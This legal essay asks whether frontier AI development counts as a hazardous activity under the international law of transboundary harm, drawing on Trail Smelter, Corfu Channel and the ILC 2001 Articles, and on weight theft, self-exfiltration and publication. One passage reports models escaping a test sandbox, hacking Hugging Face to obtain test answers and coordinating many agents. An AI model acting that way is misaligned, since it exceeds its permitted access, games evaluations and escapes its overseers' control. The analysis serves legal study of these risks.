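# Whether frontier AI development counts as a hazardous activity under the international law of transboundary harm

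## The duty not to harm other states, and how model weights can escape

International law obliges every state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other states. Lawyers call this the no-harm rule, or the duty of prevention, and it grew out of disputes over factory smoke, sea mines and shared rivers. Its fullest written version is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) (the 2001 Articles). The Commission is a United Nations body of jurists that writes down existing international law and proposes improvements to it. Its members had in mind activities such as running reservoirs, refineries and power stations. Nobody had much reason in 2001 to ask whether the rule also covers the development of frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near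 the highest level of capability at a given time.

If the rule covers frontier AI development, a state that hosts a frontier developer already owes duties to every state at risk. It must find out about the danger and take reasonable steps against it, and other states can call on it to do so before any harm occurs. If the rule does not apply, those states must find another branch of law to rely on, persuade the host state to act, or negotiate a new treaty.

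Most of the danger at issue comes from losing control of a model's weights. These are the numbers that a model learns in training, and with modest supporting software they are enough to run a copy of it. "Weight escape" means any loss of control over who holds them, whether by theft, by leak or by the model copying itself out. Four hypothetical cases make the question concrete:

- Case A: thieves steal the weights of a frontier model and use them for cyberattacks in a third state.
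- Case B: stolen weights help someone make a pathogen.
- Case C: a model still under development breaks into foreign computer systems, though nobody told it to.
- Case D: a developer publishes its weights on purpose.

In each case, the question is what the state of origin owed to the states that were harmed. The state of origin is the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity takes place. If a company trains its models in its home state, that state is the state of origin.

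### From smelter fumes to a general duty

In the 1930s a Canadian company ran a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. Sulphur dioxide from the plant damaged trees, soil and crops across the border in Washington State, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The two governments signed a convention at Ottawa in 1935 and referred the dispute to three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian, assisted by scientists. The United Nations' official report, *Trail smelter case* (1941), contains two awards, from April 1938 and March 1941.

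In its famous second award, the tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or to let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state or to people and property there. This rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and the evidence of injury was "clear and convincing". The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and ordered the smelter to stop causing damage.

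Canada was held responsible for a private company's emissions, and the host state of an AI developer would be in the same position. The tribunal set a fairly high threshold, though, and it was writing about fumes. Much of the later argument is about how far its statement extends to other kinds of harm.

Eight years later the International Court of Justice (the UN's main court, which hears disputes between states) recognised a related duty in a case about naval mines. On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north from Corfu through a channel that the British navy had earlier cleared of mines. In Albanian waters the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the destroyer *Volage* struck another after taking her in tow. Britain put its losses at 44 dead and 42 injured, according to the ICJ's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949), and three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines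 in the same channel.

Albania replied that nobody had proved it laid the mines, and the Court did not find that it had. As UNEP recounts, the judges inferred from circumstantial evidence that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge. The Court held Albania responsible because it knew and gave no warning. The vote was 11 to 5, according to the ICJ's own summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). The key passage appears in *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), from IILJ, a law institute at New York University. The Court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity", on the freedom of shipping, and on the obligation of every state "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for conduct that infringes other states' rights. That last obligation is the Corfu Channel principle.

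This principle is broader than the Trail Smelter holding because the Court referred to the rights of other states in general, without mentioning fumes or the environment. Governments that want a rule against cyberattacks from foreign territory therefore tend to invoke it, though other governments dispute that it binds them in cyberspace. It is narrower in that it requires the state to have knowledge. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the judgment: the state knew of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state could actually have prevented or reduced it. The mere presence of the source on the state's territory does not prove knowledge. A government that has never examined how its AI developers guard their weights could therefore have a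 better defence under this principle than under the 2001 Articles, because the Commission wanted states to look for hazardous activities, not just respond to those they happen to hear of.

Under Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1972, states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities "within their jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state. Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration repeats this almost word for word, but refers to states' development policies as well as their environmental policies when describing the sovereign right. Neither declaration is a treaty, but both widened the Trail Smelter principle from fumes to environmental damage of any kind, and from a state's territory to anything under its jurisdiction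 or control. They were narrower in that they refer only to the environment, while the tribunal had also protected people and property.

### How the duty became binding, and what it demands

Customary international law is unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It binds even states that never signed a treaty on the subject, so any part of the no-harm rule that has become custom applies to them too.

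In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice recognised that every state has a general duty to ensure that activities under its jurisdiction and control respect the environment beyond its borders, and that this duty is part of "the corpus of international law relating to the environment". In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute over factories Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina, the Court held that a state must "use all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It also treated an environmental impact assessment as a requirement of general international law for industrial projects that may cause significant cross-border harm. The United Nations' *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2013), a report by the Secretary-General,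 reprints that passage.

The Court went further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It applied the duty to the climate system, where the harm is cumulative and every state contributes to it, and rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm from one state to another, as in the earlier cases. This gives some support for applying the duty to AI, because it shows that the Court does not limit the duty to the kinds of dispute in which it first arose. The support is limited, however, because each of these rulings is about harm to the environment. None establishes that customary international law requires the same care about harm to a foreign bank's computers, or to people whom a criminal infects on purpose.

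The duty requires due diligence, which is a standard of conduct. A state that makes reasonable efforts to prevent the harm has complied even if the harm happens anyway. The idea is older than environmental law. In the *Alabama* arbitration, after the American Civil War, the United States complained that Britain, a neutral, had failed to stop its shipyards from building Confederate warships. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care that governments "ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The United States wanted a diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". The tribunal leaned towards the American version, as the International Law Commission notes in its commentary, and it faulted the British case for overlooking a neutral's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. On that reasoning, a host state could not excuse itself by pointing out that its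 statutes gave it no power over AI companies.

The modern standard is proportional in the same way. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, reports that the 2025 opinion calls for more demanding conduct when harm is more likely or more serious. A state may not ignore plausible signs of danger just because the science is unsettled. The Commission expects some vigilance from every government, but more from a rich state with a well-developed administration than from a poor one. After pollution from the Sandoz chemical company reached the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not exercised due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

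### Why the Commission wrote the 2001 Articles

Since 1955 the Commission had been working on state responsibility, the law of what follows when a state does something internationally wrongful. That work did not cover lawful activities, such as running a nuclear plant or launching a rocket, which can do terrible damage in a neighbouring state even when the operators take every care. Pemmaraju (2023) recounts the history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. He was the Commission's Special Rapporteur (the member who drafts the reports and proposals on a topic) when it finished the text. Roberto Ago, who held the same post for state responsibility, had argued that answering for lawful risks rests on an "entirely different basis" from answering for wrongs. So in 1978 the Commission opened a separate topic on the consequences of acts that international law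 does not prohibit. Its first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wanted rules that would regulate dangerous activities "without recourse to prohibition".

The topic then stuck, mostly on the matter of who should pay after an accident. Quentin-Baxter's successor, Julio Barboza, at first relied on strict liability for states, meaning that the state pays whether or not it was at fault. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful. Developing countries had a further worry, with the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in mind, where an American multinational had controlled the chemical plant: why should the host state answer for risks that a foreign company managed and understood far better than it did? Barboza proposed in 1989 that a state should have obligations only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the activity. He later turned this into a presumption that the state did know, and that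 did not satisfy the developing countries either. (A small state that hosts a foreign AI company's data centre could make much the same complaint today.)

The Commission ended the impasse by deciding in 1992 to deal with prevention separately from compensation. After 1997 it gave prevention priority, and in 2001 it adopted 19 articles on the subject. In 2006 it adopted eight principles on how to allocate the loss when harm still occurs.

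The duty of prevention is less separate from state responsibility than the history suggests. A state that neglects this duty can incur responsibility for the neglect, even though the activity itself remains lawful. This suits frontier AI fairly well, because a state invoking the Articles against another would only have to argue that the host state must manage the risk, not that building powerful models is illegal. The invoking state could demand information and consultation, but it could not veto the work.

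### What binds and what is only a proposal

The Commission recommended that states turn the 2001 Articles into a convention, but they have not done so, and no state is bound by the articles as a treaty. The General Assembly expressed its appreciation in 2001, and in 2007 it commended the articles to the attention of governments "without prejudice to any future action". It has returned to the subject about every three years since, with much the same result. According to the United Nations' *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), the Assembly's legal committee agreed without a vote in November 2022 to commend the articles "once again", invite more comments on a possible convention, and put the item on the agenda of the 82nd session, which opens in 2027. The committee's list for the 2025 session, the United Nations' *Allocation of agenda items to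 the Sixth Committee* (2025), does not include it.

Courts were also slow to cite the articles. When the UN Secretary-General's staff reviewed the case law for a 2013 report, they found five decisions that referred to them. One was a 1995 dissenting opinion that cited an earlier draft. In *Pulp Mills*, the respondent, Uruguay, relied on the text to argue that it did not have to assess remote or purely speculative risks. Only the Netherlands and Qatar answered the request for examples of governments using the articles, and their replies generally reported none.

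The text still has some legal value, because parts of it may coincide with custom. Pemmaraju thinks its main duties now do: due diligence, prior authorisation based on a risk assessment, and cooperation with the states at risk. He is hardly neutral, but the Court's rulings support much of his claim. The Court has recognised a customary duty to use due diligence to prevent significant environmental harm, and in 2025 it added a duty to cooperate to protect the environment. It has also required impact assessments for risky industrial projects. But Pemmaraju's claim goes further than these rulings on prior authorisation, because article 6 requires a state to authorise in advance every activity within the Articles' scope. The Commission's definition of harm also goes further than the rulings, because it covers persons and property as well as the environment.

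Custom could also be wider than the Articles. The Commission limited its text to harm that comes about physically, chiefly to keep the project manageable, and that choice does not automatically limit the unwritten rule. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how wide that rule is. The Commission has begun to look into it by taking up "due diligence in international law" as a separate topic, with the New Zealand lawyer Penelope Ridings as Special Rapporteur (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*, 2025). Her first report is dated 4 March 2026, and the Commission debated it that July. One member called the subject "one of the most complex issues in contemporary international law" (Oyarzábal, *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, 2026). The announcement of a lecture by Ridings on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast sets out two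 possibilities. Either custom contains a general obligation not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or due diligence is merely a standard of conduct that attaches to some other obligation. The harmed state in cases A to D could rely on the general obligation if it exists, but would otherwise have to identify another one first.

### The four-part test

Because the Articles are the most precise statement of the duty that exists, they are the natural place to start, binding or not. Article 1, which sets their scope, is a single sentence, and the International Law Commission finds four criteria in it, counting a definition from article 2. An activity has to meet all of them:

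1. International law does not prohibit the activity.
2. The activity takes place, or someone plans it, in the territory of a state or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control.
3. The activity involves a risk of causing significant transboundary harm, that is, significant harm in a state other than the state of origin.
4. The harm would come through the physical consequences of the activity.

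International law contains no general ban on training or publishing AI models, so the requirement that the activity not be prohibited is easy to meet. The territorial requirement should also be easy to meet, because the Commission treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. Where more than one state has jurisdiction over an activity, each must comply, so two governments may be answerable for a company with its head office in one country and its data centre in another.

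The risk criterion requires a risk of "significant" harm, which is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. This is a lower bar than the "serious consequence" of Trail Smelter. Both a low probability of disaster and a high probability of lesser but still significant harm can qualify. The Commission measures risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a developer's sincere belief that its model is harmless is not decisive.

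The obvious obstacle to classing frontier AI development as a hazardous activity is the requirement of physical consequences. The commentary requires the activity itself to have a physical quality that causes the harm, which the Commission illustrates with stockpiled weapons. A smelter plainly meets this requirement, but it is much less clear whether model weights do, since they are a file of numbers.

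### What weights are and how they get out

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. Training, which accounts for nearly all the expense, adjusts the weights over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips until the output is good. The finished weights are stored as an ordinary file. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. To run it, the holder needs software, much of which is freely available, and a server with enough high-end chips, which is expensive to buy but can be rented.

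Ordinary customers never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers, or on those of a cloud company working with it. The developer can watch for misuse, block requests, close accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. These controls depend on the weights staying on those servers, because someone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight. A copied model will still refuse dangerous requests because it was trained to, but a holder with some skill can remove that behavior through further training, for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build.

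A stolen copy of a model's weights also cannot be recalled. Copying leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for some time. The copy works as well as the original, does not wear out, and needs no connection through which the developer could switch it off. Its holder can make further copies in minutes or hours, and recovering one of them or arresting the thief does not remove the others. In Trail Smelter, the tribunal could order the plant to stop causing damage and expect the order to work, because the fumes came from the plant. If the host state shuts down an AI developer the day after a theft, the stolen copy still works. Almost everything useful that a state can do about an escape of weights therefore has to be done beforehand.

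Model weights can escape in broadly the same ways as any other valuable file. Outsiders can break into the developer's network or a supplier's. An employee or contractor with legitimate access can take a copy for money, out of conviction or under pressure from a foreign government. A partner who received the weights lawfully can pass them on, or someone can expose them through carelessness. Weights can also escape in a way specific to AI, because developers increasingly let models operate computers by themselves, and a model with enough access and skill could copy its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control.

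Cases A and B begin with theft. In case D the developer gives up control deliberately, so the weights do not strictly escape, but they are just as impossible to recall. In case C the model can stay on the developer's own servers and reach into foreign systems over the network. This makes it the case most like the smelter in one respect: the source of the harm remains on the host state's territory, where the government could order someone to turn it off.

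## Which activity is being judged, and what "hazardous" means

Article 1 of the 2001 Articles applies to an "activity", and whether that activity counts as hazardous can depend heavily on how a lawyer describes it. In case A, which involves a theft, the host state could describe the activity as software research in which a company adjusted some numbers until a program wrote better code. The injured state could say that the company kept, with poor security, something that any thief can turn into a team of hackers. Both descriptions are true. A court would probably see nothing hazardous if it adopted the first, but might easily be persuaded of a hazard if it adopted the second.

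"Frontier AI development" covers several different activities. The breakdown below mostly follows Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which goes through developers' work stage by stage to assess how well American tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) deals with each part.

| Activity | Main risk to other states | What the developer can still do about it |
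|---|---|---|
| Training a model and enhancing its abilities | Little direct risk, but the dangerous abilities come from here | Stop, or train the model not to use some abilities |
| Storing the weights | Theft by outsiders or insiders | Improve security beforehand; almost nothing afterwards |
| Testing and using the model internally | The model gets out of its test environment and acts on outside systems | Shut it down, once somebody notices |
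| Serving the model to customers | Customers misuse it, or it malfunctions | Monitor use, block requests, close accounts, retrain |
| Publishing the weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards and use every ability the model has | Almost nothing |

Training seems the obvious activity to judge because it produces the dangerous model, though a training run harms nobody abroad if the weights never leave the building. Training also happens in stages. The first stage produces a model that can only predict how a text continues. Skill at programming comes largely from later rounds of training, and the ability to operate a computer comes partly from software that developers add around the model. A model can therefore become hazardous some time after its weights first exist.

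Storing a model is an activity that is easy to overlook. Ramakrishnan points out that if an insider stole a badly guarded model and used it to kill people, American product liability would not cover the developer's carelessness, because the developer had not sold or distributed anything. The 2001 Articles do not have this gap, since article 1 does not require a sale.

Each side can abuse the choice of description. The host state can divide the activity into parts that each look harmless, arguing that training hurt nobody, that storage is only keeping a file, and that a thief caused the harm. No one would accept this from a chemical company that wanted its reactor, tanks and waste pit judged as three unrelated activities. The injured state can condemn "AI development" as a whole, though most of it threatens no one. The fairest description is probably a fairly narrow one that specifies the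 developer, whether it is keeping, testing or publishing the model, what the model can do, and what safeguards are in place. A government can also act usefully at that level, because it can tell a company to guard a particular model better.

### The four cases in full

In case A, the activity to judge is storing the weights. A criminal group steals them, runs them on rented chips in a second state, and breaks into the computers of hospitals and banks in a third.

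Case B starts with the same theft, but the weights reach someone who trains away the model's refusals and uses it to learn how to make a pathogen. The disease then spreads across several countries. Nobody is publicly known to have done this. But OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of its models had reached that point, according to Ramakrishnan.

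Something very like case C has already happened. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one still under development, were running in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the internet except for an internal system that supplied software for the tests. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that system, reached the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the problems they had been set. At the height of the attack, about 1,200 AI agents were working together through a message board they had created, according to a report that OpenAI commissioned from the evaluation group METR.

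OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed the escape on 21 July, according to *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face*, an article by the American law firm Vorys. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro 2026) reports that the company had taken nearly a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and that it later disclosed breaches of several other services. The activity to judge in Case C is internal testing. The case assumes that the victim's servers are in another country and that the damage is worse than some stolen test answers.

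In case D, a stranger abroad downloads the published weights months later, strips out the safeguards and uses the model for an attack like the one in case A or case B. Nobody had to steal anything from the developer. Publication also let outside researchers study the weights directly and weakened a few large companies' monopoly on the technology. Those benefits matter when a government decides what precautions are reasonable, but they do not reduce the risk.

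### Why the Commission refused to write a list

The International Law Commission considered several suggestions to annex a list of hazardous activities, which states could have extended or shortened later. A list could have avoided arguments over how to describe an activity, but the Commission rejected the idea for two reasons. First, any list would be incomplete and would soon go out of date as technology changed. Second, and more fundamentally, only a few activities, such as nuclear power and space launches, are extremely dangerous, and most of those have special rules of their own. For other activities, the Commission thought the risk depends primarily on the particular application, the specific context and the manner of operation, which a generic list cannot capture. States can still include lists in regional or bilateral agreements or in their own laws. Some environmental treaties have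 lists, which include crude oil refineries, thermal power stations and plants that produce enriched nuclear fuel.

The refusal to include a list helps the first step of the argument that the Articles cover AI. A list from 2001 would certainly not have included frontier models, and a host state could have treated the omission as deliberate. Without a list, the fact that nobody was thinking of AI in 2001 proves very little. The emphasis on manner of operation also suits AI, because the same model weights pose quite different risks on an isolated machine and on a server that hundreds of employees can access.

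If risk depends on application and context, nobody can establish once and for all that frontier AI development is hazardous. An injured state has to make the case again for each model and developer, and it lacks the facts about abilities and security that the company, and perhaps the host government, has. The case is even harder to make for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot say in advance how the models will be used.

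A host state might argue that good security makes storing a model safe, so its careful developer is not engaged in a hazardous activity and the duty to require good security never arises. The Articles partly answer this circular argument in two ways. They cover activities with a low probability of disaster, so a well-maintained dam above a foreign town can still fall within them. The duty in article 3 also includes identifying which activities are risky, and the Commission describes this obligation as continuing, so a government cannot simply assume that its developers are careful.

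### The reservoir after the earthquake

An activity can also become hazardous after it has begun. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. Continuing to operate it is then an activity that involves risk, and the Articles apply from that point. The same holds if scientists discover an inherent weakness in a structure or its materials.

The discovered weakness is the closer match for AI, because what changes is people's knowledge. A developer might keep an older model on an ordinary company server because its tests found nothing alarming. A year later, researchers might find that the model can plan intrusions into industrial control systems if it is given better tools and a little extra training. The model's weights would be the same, but storing them would now involve a risk that was not apparent before. The host state would have to respond,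 for instance by making the developer move the weights somewhere safer or delete them. Such discoveries should be fairly common. Ramakrishnan notes that small amounts of further training or added software often raise a model's performance considerably, and that the most effective methods may be discovered only after release.

The example is much less useful in case D. The owner of a cracked reservoir can drain it, but a developer that learns of a dangerous ability a year after publication cannot get the copies back. An injured state would therefore have to ask what a properly informed observer ought to have known on the day of publication. The host state would reply that the state of origin does not in general bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, as the Commission accepts. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because developers know that abilities emerge late even if they may not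 foresee a particular one.

A similar point arose in the 1860s in the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, where water from a mill owner's new reservoir escaped through badly filled mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner lost even though he did not know that the shafts connected with the mine. English judges later softened the rule, as UK Human Rights Blog explains, so that the type of harm has to be foreseeable but the way it comes about does not. The post applies this reasoning to the July 2026 escape. OpenAI may have had a decent excuse the first time, if the flaw in its software was not reasonably evident. Its excuse would be weaker a second time, and so would Anthropic's, because both companies now know much more about what their models can do.

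None of this is international law, and English courts now give *Rylands* only a limited role. But the Commission's objective test of risk gives much the same result. Since July 2026, no government that hosts a frontier developer can plausibly say that nobody could have imagined an escape from a test environment.

### Hazardous, ultrahazardous, abnormally dangerous

Three similar terms run through this debate, and commentators on AI often move between them without notice.

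The word "hazardous" appears in the title of the 2001 Articles but not in article 1. "Hazardous activity" is shorthand for any activity that meets the four criteria of the scope test, and states have a duty of care regarding such activities.

In its commentary, the Commission calls an activity "ultrahazardous" if its danger is rarely expected to materialise but could cause grave harm if it did. The Articles cover these activities as hazardous ones and contain no separate rules for them. The label still has some effect, because a state owes more care when the danger is greater.

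"Abnormally dangerous" is a term from United States tort law, where "ultrahazardous" means the same thing. Standard examples are blasting with dynamite and storing explosives in a populated area. A company that does something abnormally dangerous is strictly liable, which means it must pay for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), judges deciding whether an activity qualifies consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is.

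So an American court could hold that testing frontier models is abnormally dangerous and order a developer to pay, without finding that the United States government had done anything wrong. A state could also breach its duty of care by ignoring terrible security at an AI company whose work no American court would call abnormally dangerous. The tests differ because they serve different purposes. Strict liability exists largely for risks that remain after everyone has been careful, so judges ask whether care would make the activity safe. The 2001 Articles can cover an activity even if ordinary care would make it safe, because that is a good reason to oblige a state to insist on such care. They can also cover common activities, such as oil refining.

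### The 2026 proposals to use the tort category for AI

The Hugging Face incident revived the argument for strict liability. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove, just as blasting always carries some risk of flying debris. Under strict liability, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it could both be liable for the full harm, and juries would not have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what counted as reasonable care. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by the risk of injury and property damage, not data theft or financial loss. The 2001 Articles raise a similar difficulty because they require the harm to arise through an activity's physical consequences.

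The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a narrower model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Developing such a model counts as ultrahazardous only if the model causes a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. In case D, a developer that publishes weights is strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use, including use of modified versions.

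Waiting for a catastrophe before calling an activity hazardous is a workable way to decide who pays, but it would be useless for deciding what a state must prevent, because nobody could apply the test until prevention had failed. Under the 2001 Articles, risk counts before any harm occurs, and harm alone does not prove that there was a risk.

The third proposal comes from the law professor Gabriel Weil, whose *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the framework Weil presented earlier in the year combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. One of Weil's reasons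 is that ordinary negligence law requires a victim to show that the missing precaution, such as more safety tests, would have prevented the injury. That is hard to show when nobody can trace what happened inside the model.

Courts may soon have to decide this question. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). But strict liability faces considerable obstacles. Judges are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, and they seldom hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object that has left its control.

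The main objection is that the danger lies in how people misuse a model, not in making or releasing it. American courts treat the improper use of guns, rather than their sale, as the dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan adds that an activity in common usage cannot count as abnormally dangerous under the most recent restatement of American tort law (an influential summary by leading lawyers), and that powerful models are spreading fast. A developer would also have to pay for all the harm its model did while collecting only part of the benefit, so it might withhold abilities that doctors or security engineers badly need.

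Strict liability may give poor incentives when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways. The safer way carries a 1% chance of a trillion dollars in damage, and the more profitable way carries a 1% chance of five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. If it were liable only when careless, it would have a reason to choose the safer release, which might persuade a jury that it had been careful.

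Little of this applies to the duty of states. Common usage is irrelevant under the Articles, and a standard of reasonable care leaves room for weighing benefits. If anything, the bankruptcy example supports prevention, since it describes harm that no company could compensate for. The point about misuse does apply, and is serious, in cases A, B and D, where someone else chooses to do the harm, but not in case C, where nobody misused anything.

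### Can developing a technology be hazardous before anyone uses it?

A host state might still object that the duty of prevention covers the use of dangerous technology but not research into it. Lawyers have already debated this question for solar geoengineering, a group of proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. The best-known method would use aircraft to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, perhaps for centuries. It might disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer, and temperatures would jump if the spraying stopped. No country does it yet, but the United States, China and the European Union all fund research.

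Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that the customary duty of prevention already binds states during both research and deployment, but leaves open whether research calls for the same level of care. She also concedes that no court has yet found a breach of the duty where no material harm had occurred. Legal scholars accept that such a breach is possible. Two judges in *Pulp Mills* thought a preventive approach was especially compelling where harm cannot be undone, which suits the case of model weights, but they were writing in dissent.

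Policy advisers who have drawn a line have grouped some research with deployment. The European Union's chief scientific advisers, for example, recommended a moratorium on solar geoengineering that would cover large-scale outdoor experiments as well as deployment. The sensible distinction seems to be whether the work can affect anyone outside the laboratory. Releasing tonnes of particles into the stratosphere from a plane can do so even when the purpose is research, unlike simulating the particles on a computer. By that standard, the July 2026 test counts as an outdoor experiment, although its organisers believed it was contained.

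Training is harder to place. Here AI development looks more dangerous than geoengineering research, because it produces the thing that does the harm, not just the knowledge of how to build it. Someone who steals a climate simulation still needs a fleet of aircraft and many years to change the weather, while someone who steals a finished model's weights needs only a server. On the other hand, spraying particles would affect other countries' weather without further action by anyone else, whereas a stolen model does nothing until the thief uses it.

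The Articles also leave little room for a general research exemption. Article 2 defines the state of origin as the one where hazardous activities "are planned or are carried out", so the duty can begin before the activity does. A government that knows a company is about to train a model with serious hacking abilities and keep it on a poorly protected network would have trouble arguing that it may wait until the model is finished before acting.

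## Whether the risk is large enough

Article 2(a) of the 2001 Articles sets a threshold of risk that an activity must meet for the Articles to apply. Almost any activity could hurt somebody abroad. Without the threshold, governments would have to consult their neighbours about every warehouse near a border, because it might burn down and send smoke into the next country. Keeping, testing or publishing a frontier model must meet the threshold too.

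### Probability and magnitude together

The threshold depends on the combined effect of the probability of an accident and the damage it would do. The International Law Commission took this formula from a 1990 code of conduct on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes that cross borders. The two kinds of risk in article 2(a), a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, are the ends of a spectrum, so a moderate chance of fairly serious damage can also qualify. A very low probability of merely significant harm does not qualify.

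The commentary doesn't give a figure for "low". It also doesn't mention a very low probability of disaster, which is how a sceptic would describe case B. The Commission expected decisions to be made case by case, based more on facts than on law. The text therefore offers little to settle a dispute between two governments over whether a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic is large enough.

Harm is "significant" if it has a real detrimental effect, measurable by objective standards, on something like health, industry, property, the environment or agriculture. States have to tolerate lesser harm from each other. A cyberattack that shuts several hospitals for a week would be significant, since investigators could count the cancelled operations and perhaps the deaths. The theft of some test answers, which OpenAI's models tried to obtain in July 2026, probably would not be. The Commission also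 accepted that deciding what is significant involves a value judgement, which can change as people learn more or value something more highly. A day without computers does far more damage to a hospital now than it did in 2001, so an interruption that would not have been considered significant then might well be today.

### What a properly informed observer would have known

The International Law Commission's objective test applies as of the time the activity took place. If a properly informed observer saw the danger then, or ought to have seen it, the developer's ignorance is no defence.

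By late 2026 the general danger was easy to see. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update to a scientific assessment requested by governments, counted at least 12 companies with written frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks set out the tests and precautions that a developer intends to adopt as its models become more capable. A company that has planned for its model becoming dangerous can hardly claim that nobody foresaw the possibility. In June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The United States hosts several of the leading developers, so the warning came partly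 from a state of origin.

It is much less clear what the observer is supposed to know about a particular model. The developer has its own test results, its security staff's reports and any models it has not announced. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes developers' practices as highly opaque, with safety checks left largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire. If the observer knew only what was public, a developer could reduce its legal risk by keeping quiet, which would be absurd. The better reading is that the observer knows whatever the state could have found out by asking, because the Articles oblige a state to look for risky activities. The Commission did not spell this out, though, and a host state would certainly contest it.

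### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer keeps one frontier model on its servers and someone could estimate each step from theft to harm. The numbers below are made up.

| | Case A: cyberattacks | Case B: a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft in a year | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that a theft leads to the harm | 25% | 0.1% |
| Chance of the harm in a year | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50,000 |
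| Size of the harm | $2 billion | 1 million deaths |
| Average harm per year | $10 million | 20 deaths |

Nuclear power is the obvious comparison, since the Commission itself mentions the nuclear field when it discusses ultrahazardous activities. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency have set a target for existing reactors of less than about one case of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. They expected good accident management to make large releases of radioactivity at least ten times rarer, or at most about one per 100,000 reactor-years. The actual record is worse, with two disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 10,000.

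The made-up figure for case B lies between the target and the record. The comparison can therefore show only that an activity with a tiny yearly chance of disaster may still belong with those that everybody accepts as ultrahazardous. Reactor engineers can use decades of operating data to estimate how often each pump and valve fails, but nobody has comparable data for AI. If the chance that a theft leads to a pandemic were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the yearly risk would fall to 1 in 50 million, and a court could not determine from published evidence which figure was closer to the truth.

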